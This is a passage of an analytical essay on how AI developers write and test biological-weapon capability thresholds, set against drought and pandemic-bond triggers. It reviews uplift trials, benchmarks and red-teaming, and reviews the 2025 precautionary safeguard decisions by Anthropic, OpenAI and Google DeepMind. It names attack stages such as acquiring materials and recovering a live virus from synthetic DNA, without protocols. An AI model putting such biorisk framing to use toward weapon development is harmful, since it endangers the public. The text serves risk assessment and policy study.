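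The claim that the trigger itself was late is more debatable than critics allow. The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the outbreak met the trigger conditions, though they may have had many more untested cases. But even if the World Bank is right, the delay of months after the trigger is hard to excuse, and improving the conditions would not have shortened it.

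Delay is particularly expensive in an epidemic. In 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that an effective Ebola response would cost $5 million in the first month. Four months later its estimate was $490 million. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that a payout from the bonds also took about four months.

The conditions were strict partly because investors wanted convincing proof of an epidemic before they lost their money, while poor countries wanted funds early. Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked on pandemics at the World Bank, told Alloway that the triggers "had to be late" and complicated to make a payout less likely. Before the COVID-19 payment, *Consider inequality* reported that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the conditions. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums for this cover. The World Bank did not renew it when the bonds matured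 in July 2020, and closed the whole facility the next year.

### Emergencies declared on a committee's advice

WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an international emergency after hearing from a committee of experts. No set death count or growth formula triggers the declaration. Under the broad criteria, the event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through international spread, and potentially need a coordinated response.

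Madhav and colleagues think this flexibility is valuable early in an outbreak, when nobody knows much about how severe the disease is or how fast it spreads. They add that it lets political worries, such as the fear of economic damage, influence decisions. They cite an analysis of the committees' deliberations that found members had not applied the criteria consistently.

WHO was slow to declare both Ebola emergencies. It declared the West African outbreak an emergency on 8 August 2014, more than four months after the first reports from Guinea. That outbreak killed more than 11,000 people. During the Congo outbreak, WHO's emergency committee advised against a declaration three times, the last in June 2019, when the virus had already reached Uganda. WHO declared an emergency on 17 July, and by late July about 1,700 people had died.

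The committee still did better than the bonds. It reached a declaration over Congo, where the insurance never paid, and WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, eleven weeks before the outbreak met the bonds' conditions. The comparison is a little unfair to the bonds, because a declaration doesn't oblige anyone to pay hundreds of millions of dollars.

Funders have begun to tie money to these declarations. In 2024 the vaccine alliance Gavi launched a $500 million fund that relies on WHO's assessments, though a Gavi committee makes the final decision. Madhav and colleagues warn that officials may become more or less willing to declare an emergency once they know that a payment depends on it. This risk is greater if their own organisation would receive the money.

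A declaration is also all or nothing. WHO's member states discussed an intermediate alert when they revised the International Health Regulations, but the amendments they adopted in June 2024 added a higher level instead, the "pandemic emergency". An intermediate level might have helped in Congo, where the committee was worried well before it was willing to recommend a full emergency. But the hunger scale used in Somalia had intermediate levels, and donors still largely waited for the top one.

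### What carries over to AI biological risk

Drought is well suited to triggers because it recurs. *Managing Famine Risk* (Bailey, 2013) notes that the 2011 emergency was the fourth in the Horn of Africa since the turn of the millennium, and that the Sahel had its third in eight years a year later. Designers can therefore test a rainfall trigger on past seasons and count the false alarms and misses. Madhav and colleagues recommend the same exercise for epidemics, in which designers run a draft trigger on past outbreaks, see which ones would have set it off, change the numbers and try again.

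No one can do this for a catastrophic attack that an AI model made possible, because none has happened. Designers usually turn to simulations for very rare events, but a simulation of AI misuse would need to assume how many people would attempt an attack and how much a model would improve their chances, and experts disagree about both. A company could run its test on older models to see which would have crossed the threshold. That would reveal a badly set test, such as one that every model since 2023 passes, but it wouldn't show that the models above the threshold are dangerous.

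The break-even calculation for drought doesn't transfer well to biological attacks either. R could be so large that E / R is close to zero, and the formula would then favour strong safeguards at almost any probability. That is a reasonable argument for cheap precautions, but it helps much less in deciding when to halt a model, because a halt is expensive and nobody knows how often a given threshold would cause one needlessly.

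In some other respects AI is the easier case. The conditions for declaring a famine and for paying out the pandemic bonds could be met only after people had died, while a capability threshold applies before anyone has misused the model, so it is closer to a rainfall trigger. Whoever made the promise also has more direct control over the response. A donor's money was little use where al Shabaab had banned the food agencies, but a company can put filters on its own model without anyone's permission. But a company usually tests its own model and bears the consequences of the result, whereas drought insurers can rely on rainfall data that neither the insurer nor the insured controls.

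The bonds suggest two precautions. The first is to be wary of requiring several results together. A company that waits for high scores on a written test, a laboratory trial and an expert review won't act until the slowest is finished, and a laboratory trial can take longer than the time between model releases. The second is to give someone the authority and means to act even if the threshold hasn't been crossed, as the PEF's steering body had with the cash window. Madhav and colleagues consider that window one of the scheme's better features, but advise writing down who decides and on what grounds, so that its flexibility doesn't look arbitrary.

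A trigger built around the most recent disaster can also miss the next one. The World Bank wrote its cross-border condition after an Ebola epidemic that had spread through three countries, and the next large outbreak stayed almost entirely in Congo. People writing thresholds for AI have no past attack to copy, but they do have a standard scenario, in which a novice gets step-by-step help from a chatbot. A threshold written around that scenario could miss a trained scientist who needs help with only one difficult step.

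## How a biological capability threshold is written and tested

Writing a capability threshold starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse an AI model, what training and resources they have, and what harm they intend. The writers then identify the ability that would give such a person a real chance of success and look for tests that can serve as proxies for it. They also need a margin for error, a set of safeguards, and someone to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

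Karnofsky (2024) notes in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that the companies' early policies presented thresholds with little explanation of how they were chosen. He doesn't criticise the companies for this, because thorough research could have taken years while the models kept improving.

### Choosing a scenario

Karnofsky's example commitment specifies every part of the threat model, including the attacker's education, budget and deadline. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes two threat models in less detail. In the first, individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to gain access to chemical or biological weapons. In the second, which Anthropic calls "inherently uncertain", better-resourced groups, including teams with expert backing, create novel weapons.

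The novice needs ordinary professional knowledge, which a model could plausibly supply soon, while the team already has that knowledge and needs something much rarer. A test that is informative about the novice may therefore reveal almost nothing about the team, which is why Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2.

Karnofsky would reserve tripwires for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The threat should also require safeguards that are difficult to build. If an easy measure would remove the risk, a developer should adopt it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible, without waiting for a test. Finally, the damage has to remain high after society reacts. He gives the example of a model useful for fraud, where early incidents might lead banks to improve their defences before losses became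 very large.

In principle, a set of safeguards is worth having if

reduction in expected damage > cost of the safeguards, including benefits delayed or lost

Nobody can calculate the left-hand side with any confidence. Karnofsky describes researchers who study past catastrophes and ask how the risk of similar events would change if more people could cause them. At the end of 2024, none of this work had produced an in-depth public report. The choice of scenario is therefore an expert judgment, even in a policy that otherwise relies on tripwires.

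A company could avoid some of this by setting a limit on something other than capabilities. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, compares the options. A limit on risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of an attack, would most directly address what people care about, but no one can estimate that probability reliably. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to check, but computing power is a poor guide to danger. Most developers have settled on capabilities as a compromise.

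### What the current thresholds say

The Forum found that its members' biological thresholds were mostly variations on one idea, which it calls "non-expert uplift". The table compares that consensus with the thresholds of three companies. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026. The wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind is what the Forum compiled in May 2025.

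| Threshold | Who gets the help | What help counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | The model can "significantly help" them make or obtain weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and deploy them | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | The model can "functionally substitute" for a world-leading specialist in developing and deploying a novel weapon | The best AI models of 2023 |
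| OpenAI High | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or no human at all | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the production of a threat without human intervention | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind critical capability level | A "low-resourced actor" | The model can "significantly assist" them, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties | Not stated |
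| Frontier Model Forum consensus | People with limited scientific expertise | The model significantly enables them to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat | Other available resources |

Four of these six descriptions of help contain a word such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "substantially", and the verdict depends largely on how an assessor interprets that word. Suppose a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%. One assessor could call that significant because the chance has tripled, while another could point out that the novice would still almost certainly fail. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers have to use judgment here, which makes it hard to compare verdicts between companies. Karnofsky's figure of 10% would settle this case, but no one can measure it.

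The phrase "serious potential for catastrophic damages" is at least as open to interpretation. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, for the most severe harms, and gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. A weapon that could kill several thousand people might not qualify on a strict reading but obviously would on a looser one. Someone also has to decide how likely the worst outcome must be before the potential is "serious".

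Paraphrases can shift the meaning further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes CB-1 as the ability to "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. This summary leaves out deployment and the scale of the damage, so a model could meet it without meeting the policy's full wording.

According to CB-2's footnotes, a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of top international programmes, the scarce specialists number in the hundreds, and the harm must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. These details help, but assessors must still decide whether a model has replaced a specialist or has only been useful to people who were already capable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the phrase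 "functionally substitute" replaced "significantly help" in 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version covers only substitution for scarce expertise and excludes other routes to a novel weapon.

The same trial could support opposite verdicts depending on the baseline, which is shown in the last column of the table. In a hypothetical trial, novices complete a harmless stand-in task 5% of the time with the tools of 2023, 15% with the models already on the market, and 18% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 3.6 (18/5) compared with the 2023 tools, but only 1.2 (18/15) compared with the models people can already get.

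The Forum sees a case for each baseline. If developers compare each model with the latest alternatives, small increases could add up to a dangerous ability without any one model appearing to add much. Comparing with a fixed year prevents this, but becomes less relevant over time to what a particular release would change. A company could reasonably report both figures, using the fixed-year comparison to help assess how dangerous the world has become and the comparison with the latest alternatives to help assess whether withholding the model would help.

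### From the threshold to a test

Vague wording did little harm while models were weak, because a model that can't answer basic questions about biological weapons is far below the threshold on almost any reading of "significantly". Karnofsky warned that the vagueness would matter more as models improved, because developers would need harder tests and could learn little from the thresholds about how hard to make them.

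His remedy is to write a "limit eval" alongside each threshold, meaning the most demanding test of the ability that anyone could, in principle, run within about a year. For the novice threshold, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. The developer may never run this test, but designers of cheaper tests can use it as a definite target.

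The tests that are easier to run work by elimination, as knowledge questions do. If a model fails one, it lacks an ability the limit eval requires and would fail that too, so the developer can stop testing. Passing ten such tests proves much less, because the full task might require another ability, or require the model to combine all ten without a serious mistake.

Even passing the limit eval wouldn't prove that a model had crossed the threshold, since helping an amateur under controlled conditions differs from helping an attacker. But by then the developer has run out of practical ways to show that the model hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability, and act accordingly. A good policy specifies in advance what the developer will do if testing can't settle the question.

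### What each kind of test can show

Knowledge questions are the easiest tests to run. A computer can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers, and the developer can repeat the same set on every new model, so they are useful for screening and tracking progress. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, object that such question sets usually check whether an answer is right but not whether the user could have found it with an ordinary search. The sets also treat all users alike and tend to neglect the parts of an attack that aren't biology. Many avoid the most dangerous pathogens for safety reasons, so a score on harmless substitutes may not carry over to those pathogens.

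Ackerman and colleagues wrote 1,010 open-ended questions and tested one model on them. Fifteen specialists, including microbiologists and people who knew about biodefence or covert operations, rated the answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, how likely a user would be to accept them, and how hazardous they would be if made public. These ratings are much more informative than a percentage of correct answers, but each specialist had to assess roughly 200 to 400 responses. The ratings are also only experts' opinions of what the model wrote, and no novice tried to use any of it.

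A score is easier to interpret if human specialists have answered the same questions, as in the study that found o3 outperformed 94% of virologists at troubleshooting. This kind of comparison can show that a model has reached a professional standard on a narrow task, but not that a novice would know which questions to ask or notice when the model was wrong. The result also matters only if difficulty with that task is what would stop an attacker.

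In an agent task, the model works through a long problem alone, using software tools. The Frontier Model Forum considers benchmarks and representative laboratory tasks useful for showing whether a model can carry out biological research autonomously. Agent tasks are therefore particularly relevant to OpenAI's Critical level and to CB-2, which Anthropic tests partly with automated modelling and design problems. The results are often objective because a computer can check the design against known data. But the tasks take place entirely on a computer, so the model never has to deal with contaminated samples or missing equipment.

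Uplift trials match the wording of the novice thresholds most closely, because they compare what people achieve with and without the model. The Forum recommends them for judging whether a model helps non-experts troubleshoot laboratory protocols, and thinks they may also provide some evidence of whether it helps people acquire materials or avoid detection. The trials are slow, and their participants are rarely as motivated as a real attacker. A trial of one laboratory skill also doesn't test the other steps of an attack.

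In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge its answers. They can follow up a surprising answer and find problems that nobody wrote a test for, which no fixed set of questions can do. However, two experts may disagree about the same conversation. An expert also fills in gaps in the model's answers without noticing, and so can overestimate how much the model would help someone who knows less.

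For CB-2 the users of concern are experts, so Anthropic has expert teams work with the model on a demanding research problem. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the account of the November exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2. The exercise had two scenarios, with 16 participants each and a limit of 16 hours. Graders scored the teams' reports on qualities such as feasibility, and estimated how many working days the same work would have taken without the model. This estimate is close to a measure of uplift, but it is weaker evidence than the performance of a comparison group.

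*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's public evidence, points out that the CB-2 verdict depends heavily on labour-intensive exercises. This is a constraint when a company releases several models a year. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

Many of these limits rest on the belief that laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, challenge this belief, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One case from chemistry can't show how often novices would succeed in biology.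 But if Brent and McKelvey are even partly right, a model's high score on a knowledge test is more worrying than many developers have assumed.

All these tests also depend on elicitation, meaning how well testers draw out what a model can do. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic had to test versions of its models without safety training, since an attacker might get past the safeguards or steal the model. Testers also had to allow for the tools, extra training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. That month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its earlier evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had badly underestimated its models was low.

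No one has published an agreed method for combining the results. The Forum recommends assessing the results of many tests as a whole, but says it remains unclear which combination of evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but says Anthropic needs to make clear what higher result would have changed its verdict.

### Margins for error

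A developer has to act before a model reaches the threshold, because people keep getting more out of a model after it is tested. Users find better prompts, and the developer may let customers fine-tune the model. The next model may also be well along in training before anyone tests it.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, expressed the margin as a number. The company was supposed to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that counts improvements in algorithms as well as raw computing power. Call the effective compute at which a model would reach the threshold T. The tests should then give a warning at T/6. Suppose a model falls just short of the warning, and the company tests again when effective compute has grown fourfold, the interval in its 2024 policy. The next model to face the tests will be at about

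4 × T/6 = 2T/3

This is still a third below the threshold, so the company should get its warning in time.

The arithmetic is simple but requires an estimate of T, which means knowing, before any model has a dangerous ability, how quickly that ability grows with scale. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one unnamed domain "were not explicitly designed to establish" the buffer. Staff couldn't confidently predict the buffer with the company's techniques, so they had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company judged the risk minimal while abilities were improving smoothly, and removed the sixfold figure from the new version of the policy.

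Anthropic replaced the number with a burden of proof on anyone who thought a model was safe enough. They had to identify the most likely threats, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, show that determined elicitation didn't change the result, and informally forecast how much the model might improve before the next round of tests. If they couldn't make this case, the company would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic based the precautionary activation of May 2025 on this rule.

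I think this is a better rule than the sixfold buffer, because it tells the company what to do when the evidence is inconclusive.

The drawback is that a company may keep expensive safeguards on models that were never close to the threshold, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could continue for a substantial period.

Google DeepMind builds in its margin with alert thresholds, which are results on early-warning tests set so that a model should reach them before it reaches the corresponding critical capability level. An alert prompts closer assessment and preparation, but it doesn't establish that the model has reached the critical level. A false alarm at this stage leads to little more than extra work, so a company can reasonably tie the alert to a definite score, even if it would never use that score alone to decide whether to withhold a model.

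Thresholds set at several levels can also trigger safeguards well before the risk becomes intolerable, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. In May 2025 Microsoft had medium, high and critical levels for biological and other weapons. The medium level applied to a model that gives some help to an expert working on a known threat.

### The safeguards and the verdict

In Karnofsky's example, a novice could get dangerous advice by tricking the model or by obtaining a stolen copy, so the developer's safeguards have to prevent both. For CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, checks on users who get exemptions, and security controls against theft.

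For CB-2, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as these, covering a wider range of uses. It will also identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. It recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger safeguards, which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own, so its firm commitments for CB-2 are considerably weaker than the threat model seems to call for.

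Anthropic's internal specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

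The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, so a company employee largely decides what "significantly help" means in a close case. The policy requires outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A finding about CB-2 doesn't require outside review, although the trust can ask for a review of any Risk Report.

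### Leaving the deciding test open

Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy relied on evaluations specified in advance. The company dropped them because a fixed test might miss a new danger, or might be triggered by a model still well short of the capability of concern. Its most accurate tests were also changing too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These good reasons apply to any developer whose models improve faster than its tests. But without a test specified in advance, outsiders can't work out for themselves whether a model has crossed the threshold.

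The 2026 rewrite went further in the same direction. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the rewrite's fundamental design principle. In the current version, Anthropic says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or on which safeguards will then be necessary. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time.

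## When test results do not show whether the threshold was crossed

A tripwire depends on a test that gives a clear answer. Most of Anthropic's tests aim to show that a model has not crossed a threshold, so they give a clear answer only while models keep failing them. Anthropic calls these rule-out tests in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a report on the model's testing). It distinguishes them from rule-in tests, which aim to show that a model has crossed a threshold and usually require trials with people.

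Once a model passes the rule-out tests, it enters what Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity", where the results don't make a strong case for either low or high risk. A tripwire becomes unreliable there because the promised response depends on knowing whether the threshold was crossed, which the tests can't show. The developer has to act without knowing or wait for better evidence, which can take a long time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that models take longer to assess as they get closer to a threshold.

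### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released two models that month, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, and had to decide whether either had crossed the threshold it then called CBRN-3. That threshold was close to today's CB-1 and also concerned help to people with basic technical training. A model that crossed it would require the ASL-3 safeguards.

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial on paper. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of key steps. The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. The uplift from Opus 4 was therefore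 about

63 / 25 ≈ 2.5

Anthropic reports an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4, compared with 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model. Its threat analysis had concluded that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, and every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Anthropic still decided that the result was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

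That was reasonable with groups this small. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points on both the control score and the Opus 4 score. If the control group's true score were at the top of its range and the Opus 4 group's at the bottom, the uplift would be 1.3. The opposite extremes would give 6.3. Neither is likely, but a trial like this can't reliably distinguish 2.5 from 2.8.

No model could have reached the upper line of five times the control group's score, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. On this measure, the trial could show that a model had not crossed the threshold, or it could be inconclusive, but it could not show that a model had crossed it.

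The other tests disagreed with one another:

| Test | Line Anthropic used | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more adds significant risk | 2.53 |
| Two long virology tasks for an AI agent | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts allowed |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, but so was Sonnet 3.7 |
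| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better on 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory skill questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Three days of red-teaming by Deloitte | None; the experts wrote a report | Substantially more risk in some parts of the process, with critical errors remaining |

No simple rule for combining these results would have worked well. A rule that required a model to cross every line would have counted Opus 4 as safe. Sonnet 3.7 had already crossed the line on the virology questions, so a rule that required only one crossing would have set off the tripwire for a model that Anthropic considered well below the threshold. Anthropic also had little confidence in the marking of the weapons questions, on which Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor.

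Anthropic also used judgment for the smaller model, Sonnet 4. It scored 55% and 63.5% on the two agent tasks, and only scores below 50% would have ruled out that it had crossed the threshold. But the red-teamers found it similar to Sonnet 3.7, and the planning trial showed less uplift. The company concluded that Sonnet 4 didn't need ASL-3. So a result in the middle range led to stronger safeguards for one model but not the other, depending on the other evidence.

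One team tested Opus 4 and wrote a report, a second team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Some outside testers had told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic announced that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, and activated ASL-3 because it could not rule this out.

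Anthropic had made much of this decision before the tests. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it resolved to put the stronger safeguards on its next frontier model, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the safeguards working before they were required, and it expected to need practice refining them. It also reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

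The case is less informative about ambiguous evidence than it first looks, because Anthropic had the safeguards ready, had already decided to use them, and could still release the model. A company with the same results but no working filters would have had to delay the release or go ahead unprotected, and Anthropic's choice doesn't show which of these Anthropic would have preferred.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind, summer 2025

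OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, with a different argument. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated 17 July, covers a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks with software tools. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology but said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that threshold.

OpenAI reasoned that small improvements add up. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and each recent gain might look minor on its own. A company that only asked whether each new model was much more dangerous than the last could go far past the threshold without ever detecting that it had crossed it.

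The test results were inconclusive. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting questions, on which even the much older GPT-4o had beaten the average human score. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than OpenAI's other models but worse than the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on finding obscure publications. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5.

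Even these scores may overstate or understate a model's ability. A model that can browse may score higher by finding answers online that it could not work out itself. During part of SecureBio's testing, the agent apparently began answering after one short burst of reasoning, and its scores dropped below o3's.

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version that would not refuse requests. The specialists thought it could help users substantially, particularly graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skills and critical judgment, and the model made errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. Because the High threshold concerns novices, a strict reading of this evidence would have favoured concluding that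 the model had not crossed it. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5-Thinking soon afterwards, again without definitive evidence.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* covered this situation by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level. According to the company's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025), the model had enough technical knowledge in certain scenarios to reach the alert threshold, but the company needed more study to decide whether it had reached the critical level. In the meantime, the company added safeguards, including usage monitoring and interventions to stop dangerous responses.

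The card also explains that Google DeepMind might hesitate to declare a crossing because a real-world attack requires specialised skills and restricted materials, and is prone to failure. The company keeps the details of its threat models private to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check how close the model was to the threshold.

Within about three months of each other, all three companies chose caution by releasing their models with more protection. These decisions are good evidence that companies will add safeguards when it is unclear whether a threshold was crossed, but they are no evidence that companies would stop a release or a training run for the same reason. Google DeepMind's wording is the most useful to an outsider because it separates what the company had found (an alert) from what it hadn't settled (whether the model had reached the critical level).

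### A trial with 153 novices

Better evidence would have to come from a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small trial of basic laboratory work that the company ran in 2024. The trial showed no sign of uplift among its eight participants. But all of them did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, so practical inexperience might be less of an obstacle than many people had assumed. Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Sentinel Bio.

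*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 76 were assigned to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Before being assigned to a group, every participant had a four-hour lesson in using such models. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

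The study ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols and no instruction on the equipment. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

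The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, but with so few successes it could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is consistent both with models being useless and with models more than doubling a novice's chances.

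The secondary results were more favourable to the models. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, one of the central tasks, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group completed the step.

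The researchers then combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated an uplift of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is just below the 2.8 that Anthropic had treated as acceptable in its planning trial. Someone could cite this as evidence that the mid-2025 models had not crossed the threshold, but Anthropic set the 2.8 limit for written plans, and a single task is much less than a whole attack.

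The study's biggest weakness was that its tasks proved too difficult. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the central tasks. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The experts and forecasters overestimated both the novices' skill and the help the models would give them, which is a reason for caution about relying on experts alone.

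Participants with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the study, those with models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without became more convinced that they were missing out. The participants who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells.

A computer-based study published the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. It compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate. On three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices weren't getting as much help from the models as they could have.

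The two studies probably differ in part because laboratory work takes practical skills that a chatbot can't teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the participants' conversations in November 2026 and found that the models had also frequently given wrong advice (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Hong and colleagues had already noticed this in the DNA assembly task, where models often recommended the wrong materials. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 give more accurate advice.

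Not knowing why the novices failed is a serious problem for anyone using the trial to make a decision. A better model might not have helped much if they were clumsy, but if the advice was wrong, the result is weak evidence about a model that gives correct advice. GPT-5 was released about two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only days before. The paper appeared six months later. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

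A trial on this scale is therefore more useful for testing assumptions about people than for judging a particular model. It can show how often novices succeed without AI and where they get stuck, and those findings should remain valid longer than the uplift figure.

### Two readings of the evidence

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the studies available in December 2024 and concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. In an experiment with 45 participants by the research organisation RAND, teams with a model and the internet wrote plans for a biological attack that scored no better than those of teams with only the internet. OpenAI's study of 100 participants found no statistically significant uplift from GPT-4. An earlier study had reported that models could make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison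 group using only the internet.

They also wanted researchers to analyse the whole chain of steps from intention to release, since a better plan helps with only part of it.

Brent and McKelvey, writing for RAND a year later, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about models from the same period. They argued that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They disputed the importance of tacit knowledge, and they reported that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance, in long conversations, for recovering a live, disease-causing virus from synthetic DNA.

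The disagreement is largely about what counts as evidence. Peppin and colleagues wanted a measured difference between people with and without a model, while Brent and McKelvey judged whether a model could describe what a project needs to succeed.

Later evidence counts against the sceptics' conclusion about information. The planning trial for Opus 4 and the study by Zhang and colleagues both found large gains for people who had models over people who had only the internet. Peppin and colleagues had not ruled out that later models would be more dangerous. Their argument about the rest of the chain has held up better, because novices with newer models than the ones Peppin and colleagues reviewed still mostly failed in the laboratory.

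That failure also counts against Brent and McKelvey's strongest claim. They knew enough to recognise accurate guidance, but a novice has to ask the right questions, spot the mistakes and then do the work. However, the volunteers in the trial had only half-days for eight weeks, while a determined attacker might have much more time and try much harder.

Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio further supported Brent and McKelvey's side in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* in October 2026. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. The trial partly fits this, since more than half of the internet group grew cells without help from a model. But very few people in either group completed all three central tasks, so the argument depends on how much of that difficulty an attacker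 could avoid.

### The uneven burden of proof

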